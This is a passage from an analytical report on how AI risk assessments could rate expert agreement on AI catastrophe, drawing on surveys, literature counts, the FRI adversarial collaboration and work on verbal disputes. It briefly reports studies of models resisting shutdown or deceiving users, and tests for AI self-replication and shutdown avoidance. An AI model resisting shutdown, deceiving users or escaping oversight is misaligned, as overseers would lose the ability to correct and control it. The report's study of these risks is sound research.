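Their framework is meant for past policies, but an AI assessment could also use it for a finding such as "this training method makes models less likely to deceive their users". Different laboratories can measure that effect and compare the sizes they find. The framework doesn't easily apply to AI catastrophe, because nobody can compare outcomes after the event.

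Even where the method works, it takes a lot of work. Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues, in *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments*, warn that the evidence on climate change is growing exponentially and that author teams have trouble keeping up. A long search period is a further problem in AI, because systems have changed so much in ten years that two papers with opposite conclusions may be about very different systems. Oreskes could reasonably combine papers from 1993 to 2003 because the physics of greenhouse gases didn't change in that time.

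### Who writes about AI catastrophe

There appears to be no published count of this kind for positions on AI catastrophe. A review on a neighbouring subject, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), shows what the coding rules might look like. It codes a study as positive if the study reports only benefits, and as negative if it reports only harms. If a study reports both, the review uses the overall direction its authors state, or codes it as neutral if there is no clear overall tendency. The review also merges versions of the same study into one, which would matter in AI, where work often appears as a preprint and then at a conference.

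Rules like these are reasonable for studies that measure benefits and harms, but they would misclassify much AI safety research. A paper that introduces a better way to detect deception in a model would count as positive because it reports a benefit and no harm, even though its authors may have done the work out of fear of a catastrophe.

The papers that do take a position are unlikely to represent the field. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that hardly any scholarly publications rigorously and systematically oppose the case for existential risk. It names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one exception. On the other side, it cites influential books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark on how AI could threaten humanity.

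Sceptics often express their views outside journal articles and conference papers, so a literature search that counts only those would miss them. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk, questioned at a conference in June 2023 whether such worries deserve serious attention. Field cites posts on the social network X for the opposed estimates of Yampolskiy and LeCun.

Sceptical papers may be scarce because the case for concern is difficult to refute, since anyone with a decisive objection could build a reputation by publishing it. But researchers who think the risk is negligible also have much less reason to spend months writing about it than those who think it is the most important problem in the world. Many sceptics may also be unprepared to write a detailed rebuttal, since Field found that the least concerned experts tend to know the least about safety concepts.

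This difference in motivation could by itself make the literature very lopsided. If a field is evenly divided but worried researchers are nine times as likely as the others to write about catastrophe, they will write nine out of ten papers on the subject. Selection could also work in the other direction. Researchers at AI companies might keep alarming opinions out of their papers to avoid trouble with their employers, and reviewers at technical conferences might object to speculation about extinction.

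Most of the papers on either side also don't test the claim directly. A laboratory experiment can show that a model sometimes resists being switched off. That supports one step in an argument that also requires AI systems to become far more capable, keep pursuing harmful goals and defeat human attempts to stop them. Someone classifying the paper would have to decide whether it "accepts" that a catastrophe is likely, when its authors may have claimed only that one model behaved badly in one test.

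Combining the levels of agreement on separate steps doesn't solve this. If 80% of researchers accept each of four steps, the share who accept all four could be anywhere from 20%, if a different fifth rejects each step, to 80%, if the same people accept every step. When separate papers study separate steps, the literature can't show where in that range the true figure lies. In interviews for *Confident, likely, or both*, IPCC authors said they commonly merge several claims from a chapter into one broader claim with a single rating, so an AI team that followed their practice would often face this problem.

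### A count of one hundred invented papers

Suppose a team wants to rate agreement on the finding "the chance of AI catastrophe is at least 10%", with no limit on when the catastrophe might happen. It collects one hundred papers about the future of advanced AI. Eighteen accept the finding, two reject it and eighty take no position. Real papers would be harder to classify than this example implies, because few state a probability and the coders would often have to decide whether "a serious risk" means at least 10%.

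The team has chosen its cut-offs in advance. Agreement is low if fewer than 50% of papers accept the finding, medium from 50% to 80%, and high above 80%. The rating then depends on how the team treats the eighty silent papers:

| Treatment of the silent papers | Share accepting the finding | Agreement rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, so left out | 18 of 20 (90%) | High |
| Dissent | 18 of 100 (18%) | Low |
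| Missing, with nothing assumed | Between 18% and 98% | Cannot be determined |
| Missing, filled in from a survey | About 59 of 100 (59%) | Medium |

Leaving out papers that state no position follows the calculation behind the 97.1% figure for climate change. This makes sense if their authors have no opinion or consider the matter too obvious to mention. But in AI, some authors may not mention the risk because they think it is obviously serious, and others because they think it is obviously absurd.

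Treating silence as dissent has some logic, though it seems harsh. An author who believed that the technology in the paper had a 10% chance of ending human civilisation might be expected to mention that risk. But researchers often leave their wider worries out of technical papers, and a paper on faster computer chips may omit the subject because it is irrelevant.

Treating silence as missing data is the most honest option when nobody knows what the silent authors think. Their papers could all belong on either side, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. That range includes all three ratings, and the literature can't narrow it.

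The last row of the table uses information from outside the literature. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 51% of the combined answers gave a probability of at least 10%. If the same share of the eighty silent papers came from researchers who accept the finding, that would add about 41 papers, for a total of 59. But the survey had a response rate of about 10%, so its respondents may not resemble those researchers. The team would also be relying on a poll for most of its answer, as Staley and Rehg suggested it do from the start.

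Shared authorship can change the rating too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps research on AI safety and AI ethics as networks. In one kind of network, each point is a paper, and papers with more authors in common are closer together. The study uses shared authorship instead of citations because citations are a noisier sign of how researchers receive one another's ideas.

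An assessment team could use a map like this to find papers that aren't independent. If twelve of the eighteen papers that accept the finding come from one tight network of co-authors, the team might count them as one. That would leave seven in favour and two against, or 78% agreement, and the rating would drop from high to medium with no new dissenting papers.

Twelve papers by the same people should count as fewer than twelve separate judgements, but probably more than one, since each paper can contain new evidence. The map doesn't show how much weight each paper should get, and it would miss papers by unconnected authors that rely on the same premise. For example, two groups that have never met might both base their case on instrumental convergence, and if that argument is wrong, both cases are weakened.

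If the evidence is limited, a team that leaves out the eighty papers that don't address the question could report medium confidence, as most of the interviewed IPCC authors would have done, while a team that counts those papers as dissent could report no confidence level.

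## Agreement between rival research communities

Twelve papers from one network of co-authors can look like broad support for a finding, as can twelve votes from people nominated by the same colleagues. A team can guard against this by rating agreement between rival research communities. Agreement would then be high only if camps with different methods, assumptions and incentives accept the same finding. Acceptance by twenty safety researchers and twenty of their critics may be enough for a high rating, but acceptance by ten thousand researchers from one camp is not enough if the other camps reject the finding.

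### Why agreement between rivals is stronger evidence

Agreement on a finding is much stronger evidence when the people who agree don't share errors. Rival camps are less likely to share errors than close colleagues, because they use different methods and have different incentives. But if both camps rely on the same flawed experiment, the second camp's agreement adds no evidence.

Real camps also have leanings. Suppose the finding is that advanced AI systems will tend to resist being switched off. A worried camp might accept it 95% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false, because it fits what the camp already believes. A sceptical camp might accept it 50% of the time if it is true and only 5% of the time if it is false. If the two camps otherwise make independent mistakes, their verdicts multiply the odds by these factors:

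| | Sceptical camp accepts | Sceptical camp rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried camp accepts** | 16 | 0.83 |
| **Worried camp rejects** | 1.25 | 0.07 |

Most of the factor of 16 comes from the sceptics, who would seldom accept such a finding if it were false. The odds hardly change when the camps split as everyone expects. The probabilities are invented, but in general, agreement between rivals can be strong evidence for a finding even though a predictable split is weak evidence against it.

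Agreement between rival camps may meet only some of Boaz Miller's conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The camps may have the varied backgrounds and lines of evidence he wants, but they may not share standards of evidence. If one camp accepts the finding because of a theoretical argument and the other because of a few laboratory results, a failure to replicate those results would change only the second camp's mind. A team should therefore ask each camp whether it accepts the finding and what would count against it.

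### Diverse incentives and simulated experts

AI companies and regulators already face a version of this problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers usually write the safety case for their own product, so they have a motive to find it safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that executives who decide on a release see a chart with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence.

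They would associate high scientific agreement with assessment by "a diversely incentivised set of entities", so that decision-makers can be confident that bias has been eliminated. Their example is an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. High agreement there means that regulators or other outsiders have helped develop the argument and have reviewed it thoroughly. Diverse incentives can't be expected to eliminate bias, however. A developer and a regulator with opposite incentives can still rely on the same faulty test, so a team also needs assessors who use different methods.

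Elsewhere in the paper, Barrett and colleagues use a much weaker standard of agreement. They asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to play experts in 40 roles, including macroeconomist and technology futurist. They had this panel estimate probabilities for uncertain claims, such as whether executives would shut down a dangerous system under commercial pressure. After each round, they showed the panel its answers and asked again. They stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10% or after five rounds.

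Barrett and colleagues first tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's, which the researchers treat as preliminary support for the method. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its estimates were more spread out, though this result fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

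But fifty copies of one model have the same training, even if they are assigned different job titles, and probably share many errors. Their agreement is more like one expert answering consistently than like agreement between people with different incentives. The cut-off is also loose for rare events. If half the panel answered 1% and half answered 20%, the standard deviation would be 9.5 percentage points, and the procedure would count this as consensus even though the two groups' estimates differ twentyfold.

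### How to draw the camps

A team comparing camps has to decide who belongs to each. Sorting people by field is easiest because their degrees and publications are public. But a field such as machine learning contains people with almost every view of AI catastrophe, so agreement between machine-learning researchers and economists might not be agreement between rivals.

Employers are a better guide to incentives. A team could compare AI companies, universities, regulators and non-profit groups, which is close to what Barrett and colleagues have in mind. But people change jobs, and a safety researcher at an AI company may have more in common with one at a non-profit group than with colleagues who sell the product.

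Co-authorship shows who works together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* maps researchers as well as papers, and divides the researchers into those who study the safety of advanced AI and those who study AI ethics, such as bias and accountability in existing systems. The study covers twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. It used a keyword search to find papers and a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By their keywords, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and only 9.5% mixed.

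The study reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. About half would if people in two groups of similar size chose partners at random. Links through intermediaries are also rarer than chance would predict. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of possible safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when community labels are shuffled at random.

The two communities are less clearly separated than these figures suggest, because 51% of the researchers in the network have written work matching keywords from both lists. The study gives separate figures for safety authors (73.5% of collaborations within their community) and ethics authors (68.2%). These fit the overall 83.1% exactly if every collaboration counted is between two people labelled as safety or ethics authors, so the calculation apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side. An assessment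 team would also have to leave out about half of the network or assign those people to a side.

The study also calls the link between the communities fragile, since 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% after random shuffling, so it mostly reflects how much any such network depends on a few very well-connected people.

Co-authorship also doesn't show what people believe. People on the ethics side often object that work on extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Someone could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 10%.

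A team could instead sort people by their general view of AI. Field's two clusters, for example, would separate those who see AI as a controllable tool from those who expect an uncontrollable agent. The resulting groups are real rivals, but anyone who is sure AI will remain a controllable tool has already partly answered the question about catastrophe.

### Sorting people by their answer

The comparison becomes fully circular when organisers sort people by the estimate they want to compare, as in the earlier example of the long-tailed panel. Inviting only people with extreme estimates widens the gap further. If a field's estimates followed the one-peaked curve fitted earlier to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers would give estimates below 1% and about 39% would give estimates above 10%. If an organiser invited only those two groups, their medians would be about 0.06% and 32%,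 a roughly five-hundredfold difference, even though the field's estimates have a single peak.

If groups are chosen because their estimates of catastrophe differ, a rating of their agreement on that question is bound to be "low". The selection is less of a problem for findings about other questions. The same groups might still agree about when very capable AI will arrive, and that agreement would be informative because the selection didn't produce it.

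A team should repeat the comparison with a second set of labels, even if the first set doesn't depend on the finding. If agreement is high between companies and universities but low between safety and ethics researchers, a single rating would not show the difference.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The most thorough comparison of rival views on AI catastrophe sorted people by their answers because it was an adversarial collaboration, which needs participants who disagree. In this method, opponents work together under neutral moderators and try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

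The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised an adversarial collaboration because an earlier attempt at persuasion had failed. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suspected that participants hadn't engaged with each other enough or hadn't understood the arguments.

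*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes longer discussions that FRI held with a smaller group in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and from the wider effective altruism community. FRI released the results in March 2024 with a summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

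Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a call with a member of the other group in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could do this well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement.

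They still hardly moved. The table gives each group's median:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
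| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than a permanent loss of human control. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4's release, so even the small convergence was partly a reaction to the news.

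Some members of the two groups were closer together than the medians suggest. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The sceptics' own estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, differing by a factor of up to 20,000.

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know which events by 2030 would bring the groups' estimates closer together. They and the participants listed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

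A typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, started 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Averaged across the two results, weighted by how likely the pair thought each was, the gap would shrink by only about one point, or roughly 5%.

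Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects mattered even less. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

The groups were much closer on the long-run question, at 30% and 40%. That question covered a thousand years and included a halving of the population or very low human well-being as well as extinction. Because both the period and the outcomes changed, it is unclear how much each narrowed the gap. But the groups' dates for when AI would displace humans were 405 years apart, which suggests that much of the dispute was about speed.

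Rosenberg and colleagues also found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others went extinct, as many large mammals did after humans arrived. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that helps explain why discussion didn't resolve these differences. Rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates, but if their priors differ, they can still disagree however long they talk.

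For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change among trusted colleagues would signal surprising new information. It is still a reason not to count a camp's members as separate judgements, because some would follow the others.

This outcome isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of these last participants said the work had shown the conditions under which each side's theory held.

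### What two opposed groups could sign

Later efforts have looked for claims that both sides already accept. Two widely read publications from April 2025 present opposing general views of AI. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

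At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors then worked with the researcher Nicholas Carlini on a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. The first six of its eleven points come closest to findings that an assessment could rate. "Strong AGI" in the table means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

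| Both sides accept | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether that will stop being true somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology | Whether it will arrive that soon |
| AI may outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | How long such failures will last |
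| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would work on much more capable AI |

The remaining points of agreement are mostly about what people should do. Both sides oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. They support transparency, independent audits and more technical expertise in government, and they think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

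Some of this agreement means little, because both sides can accept that an outcome "may" happen even if one thinks it nearly certain and the other merely conceivable. The claim about strong AGI in the next decade is more useful, because the two sides agree on the consequence but disagree about whether the condition will hold. An AI assessment could rate agreement on such a conditional finding as high and agreement on the condition as low.

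The statement doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and its authors speak for themselves rather than for two communities. They also still have large disagreements. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why middle ground is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that the *AI 2027* side rejects, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage its risks through control without alignment.

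A more recent attempt is *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, from the research organisation RAND. In it, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aim to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI that preserves meaningful human agency, and enough stability between competing powers to achieve this. They are proposing what rivals might agree on, but the rivals haven't signed the proposal.

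### A veto for organised minorities

The main objection to requiring agreement between camps is that it gives any organised minority a veto. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and opponents of climate policy used similar methods against climate science. Both groups could achieve their aims by keeping the scientific argument looking unsettled, without having to win it.

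A rule that lets every camp block a rating of "high" rewards this strategy. Cook and colleagues reported in 2013 that 97.1% of the climate abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming accepted it. If the researchers who wrote the rest had formed a recognised camp, the rule would have prevented a rating of high agreement.

In ratings of AI catastrophe risk, a company that wants less regulation could fund sceptics to block a finding that the risk is serious, and a group that depends on public alarm could block a finding that the risk is very low. If the evidence is limited, a successful veto could also leave the finding without a confidence level.

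The rule can also block true findings when everyone is honest, because one camp's mistake is enough. The risk grows as a team consults more distinct camps. Suppose each camp independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a true finding. The chance that at least one rejects it is 19% with two camps, 41% with five, and 65% with ten.

### Entry criteria, weights and reasons

One reply is that a team could recognise a camp only if it has published work, disclosed its funding and stated what evidence would change its mind. A group paid to maintain doubt would be reluctant to provide that statement. FRI's sceptics would probably qualify. They said in advance that their median estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities described above.

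But a majority could set the conditions to exclude real dissenters. A strict test of financial independence might rule out everyone who works for an AI company, along with safety researchers who depend on a few donors. A test of past accuracy would be fairer, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

Another reply is to give the camps weights instead of vetoes. Suppose a field has 900 people in one camp, 90% of whom accept a finding, and 100 in another, of whom only 10% accept it. With the same cut-offs as in the count of papers, in which "medium" runs from 50% to 80%, three reasonable rules give three ratings:

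| Rule | Result | Agreement rating |
|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 82% accept | High |
| Every camp counts equally | 50% | Medium |
| The least convinced camp decides | 10% | Low |

Giving each camp equal weight rewards camps for splitting. If the smaller camp divided into three and nobody changed their mind, the equal-weight figure would fall to 30%, and the rating would drop to "low". Counting individuals avoids this problem, although an organised group can still gain weight by recruiting more members.

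The best weights depend on how far the members of a camp share errors. If the errors in n people's estimates have an average correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. The two camps would then be worth:

| Correlation between members' errors | Camp of 900 | Camp of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

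Even a correlation of 0.1 between members' errors almost cancels the larger camp's ninefold advantage in numbers. People who read the same papers and trust the same colleagues could easily share errors to that degree, so giving the camps equal weight is more defensible than it first appears. But the formula assumes that individuals in both camps are equally accurate, and nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe. Entry criteria are also still needed to exclude bad faith, because a camp that repeats its sponsor's opinion has a correlation near 1 and would count as one independent person.

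The team could also require any camp that rejects a finding to name the step in the argument it disputes and offer its own estimate, and the other camps could reply. This would expose an empty objection. But tobacco companies could have met this requirement, since they had plenty of reasons to offer and scientists willing to present them. Somebody would have to judge whether the reasons were good, and if the authors did that, they would largely be rating the evidence again.

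A team has good reason to raise its agreement rating when rival camps accept a finding against their inclinations, but little reason to lower a rating that rests on other grounds when the camps split as expected. This suggests a better way to limit the veto: the team could use agreement between camps only to raise ratings. An organised minority could then withhold its endorsement but couldn't downgrade a finding. On present evidence, this would not raise the rating for the size of the risk by 2100, but it might raise the ratings for some conditional findings about very capable AI.

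## Separating disputes over definitions and values from disputes over evidence

When experts split over a finding, their votes don't show what they disagree about. Two experts may give different probabilities of AI catastrophe because they use "catastrophe" for different outcomes, or because only one thinks a particular outcome would be bad. They may also read the evidence differently, or one may demand more proof before accepting a claim.

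The agreement rating is part of a judgement about how far readers can rely on a finding. It should therefore fall only when experts disagree about whether the finding is true.

| Source of the split | How to recognise it | Effect on the agreement rating |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The gap closes when everyone uses the same terms, time limit and condition | None, once the team has reworded the finding |
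| Values | Experts give an outcome the same probability but differ on how bad it would be | None |
| Evidence | Experts give different probabilities to the same clearly described outcome | Lowers it |
| Standards of evidence | Experts know the same facts but differ on what supports a claim, or on who has to prove it | Lowers it only if the difference changes their probabilities |

### What estimates of "doom" refer to

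Estimates of "doom" can cover different outcomes and time periods, and can assume different conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but humanity can recover, and as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential risks include extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Someone whose main worry is that AI will make a dictatorship permanent could therefore put the probability of existential catastrophe at 30% and that of extinction near zero.

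Grey and Segerie also describe "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. In these futures, people are safe and comfortable but feel useless because AI does everything better than they do. Whether humanity would then have lost its potential depends on what one thinks that potential is.

Several prominent warnings from 2026 differ in all three respects. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and summarises the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the subject. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The table also includes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimate of 70% was mentioned earlier.

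| | Outcome | Time limit | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | None stated | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Stated as a certainty |
| Christiano | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "The very near term" | None stated | "Meaningful risk" |
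| Williams | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hinton's 10% is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty, though the two seem to conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares are certain that everyone would soon die if someone built superhuman AI with present methods. Hinton could agree with that and still say 10%, if he thought there was a 10% chance of anyone building it within a decade. He probably doesn't reason this way, but we can't rule it out from the two figures alone.

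The same people can give very different answers about the same risks under different assumptions. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put 18 of 24 risks above 10% when they assumed business as usual. According to IDM, only five stayed above 10% when they assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A reader who saw "18 of 24" in one report and "5 of 24" in another might think two panels disagreed.

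### Wording effects in surveys

AI Impacts tests how much wording matters by giving randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of its question about extinction or severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for 2023:

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
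| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone could also use a fully controlled system to design a virus. The third question therefore describes a narrower event than the first, so its estimate should be no higher, but its median was twice as high. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%.

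No researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong may make the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the cause, a team that asked one camp the first question and another camp the third could find a twofold gap between them even if their opinions were identical.

Another question asked researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among several possible long-run effects on humanity. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Assuming that such machines will exist and including bad outcomes short of extinction or disempowerment should both raise the estimate. But the mean was well below the 16.2% for the general question, perhaps because dividing up 100% reminds people of the other things that could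 happen.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts treats the similar medians across versions as a sign that the result is robust. This reasonably supports the claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. The identical medians for "within the next 100 years" and for no time limit are harder to interpret. Researchers may think that nearly all the risk falls within those 100 years, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit.

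Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey, the mean for the general question was almost the same as the mean for all three versions combined. Wording may still have mattered, because differences between versions can cancel out in a combined mean. In 2023, the other two versions had a combined mean of 16.9%, close to the general question's 16.2%, only because one was higher and the other lower.

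The fourth survey also contains a much larger wording effect on another subject. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the two dates are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute.

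The format of an answer can affect estimates more than the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw example odds for other rare events gave far lower figures. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

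Among AI researchers, wording explains little of the spread in their answers. The means for the three versions differ by at most five percentage points, while the standard deviation within each version is 22 to 26 points. People who read the same sentence still gave very different answers, although they may have understood "severe disempowerment" differently.

### Banning the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a test for disagreements that are really about language. He starts with a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it. People who argue about this agree on everything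 the man and the squirrel did.

In Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, the "method of elimination", the parties try to restate their disagreement without the contested word. If they can, and the restated dispute isn't about words, at least part of the original dispute was real. The original dispute was probably verbal if they can't find anything left to disagree about.

Suppose one expert says that AI catastrophe by 2100 is likely and another says it is unlikely. The team bans the word "catastrophe" and close synonyms such as "doom". It then asks each expert for the probability that nobody is alive in 2100, and for the probability that AI systems run every major government and people can't remove them. If the experts' answers match on both questions, they disagreed only about the meaning of "catastrophe". They disagree about what will happen if, for example, one gives 30% and the other 1%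 for the second outcome.

They may also start to argue about what "can't remove them" means. In such cases, Chalmers advises repeating the test on the new phrase. He also suggests a shortcut of giving each party's meaning its own label. The team could ask about "catastrophe-1" (extinction) and "catastrophe-2" (permanent loss of control) and compare the answers to each.

Chalmers stresses that two people can have a verbal dispute over the same sentence that another two have a real dispute over. So if a team finds two experts who were talking past each other about AI catastrophe, it can't conclude that the whole debate is semantic. It has to check whether the particular experts whose disagreement it wants to rate are using the same terms differently.

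Experts can also seem to agree because they define a term differently. One may accept "AI catastrophe is unlikely" because she thinks extinction is unlikely, while another accepts it because he thinks permanent dictatorship is unlikely. They may not agree about the likelihood of either outcome. A team that runs the test only on disagreements will miss such cases and rate agreement too high.

The test has limits. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, points out problems with existing accounts of what makes a dispute merely verbal, and notes that philosophers often use the label without thinking much about what it means. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. A wrong diagnosis could therefore end a dispute that isn't merely verbal.

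Chalmers allows an exception when a language has too few words to express a disagreement without the banned term. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who banned it might be unable to state a moral disagreement, but the disagreement would still exist. Similarly, a team that banned "catastrophe", "bad" and "harm" could wrongly conclude that two experts with opposed values agree about everything.

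### When people argue about how to use a word

Some disputes about words are worth having, and Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. Two people can agree on exactly what an interrogator did and still argue about whether it ought to count as torture, because a community that calls it torture will treat it differently.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that many apparent disagreements are what they call metalinguistic negotiations, in which each speaker uses a word in their preferred way and so presses the other to adopt it. Both speakers may know that they mean different things by the word, but they really disagree about which meaning it should have.

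Experts may disagree about what counts as a "catastrophe" partly because they disagree about policy. If an official assessment counted permanent dependence on AI as a catastrophe, it would put dependence in the same class as extinction, and governments might then feel obliged to prevent it. This gives experts who want that policy a reason to favour the broad definition, and those who fear excessive regulation a reason to favour a narrower one.

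Fixing a definition doesn't settle this argument, since an expert whose definition was rejected may still think the team chose badly. But the argument is about what deserves alarm and has no bearing on how likely dependence or extinction is. The team should record it as a value dispute and leave the agreement rating unchanged.

### The same forecast, but only one catastrophe

In 1944, the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they hold incompatible opinions about the facts, and in attitude when they want or approve of incompatible things. For example, two people planning dinner may both know exactly what each restaurant is like but still can't agree on where to go because one wants live music and the other can't stand it.

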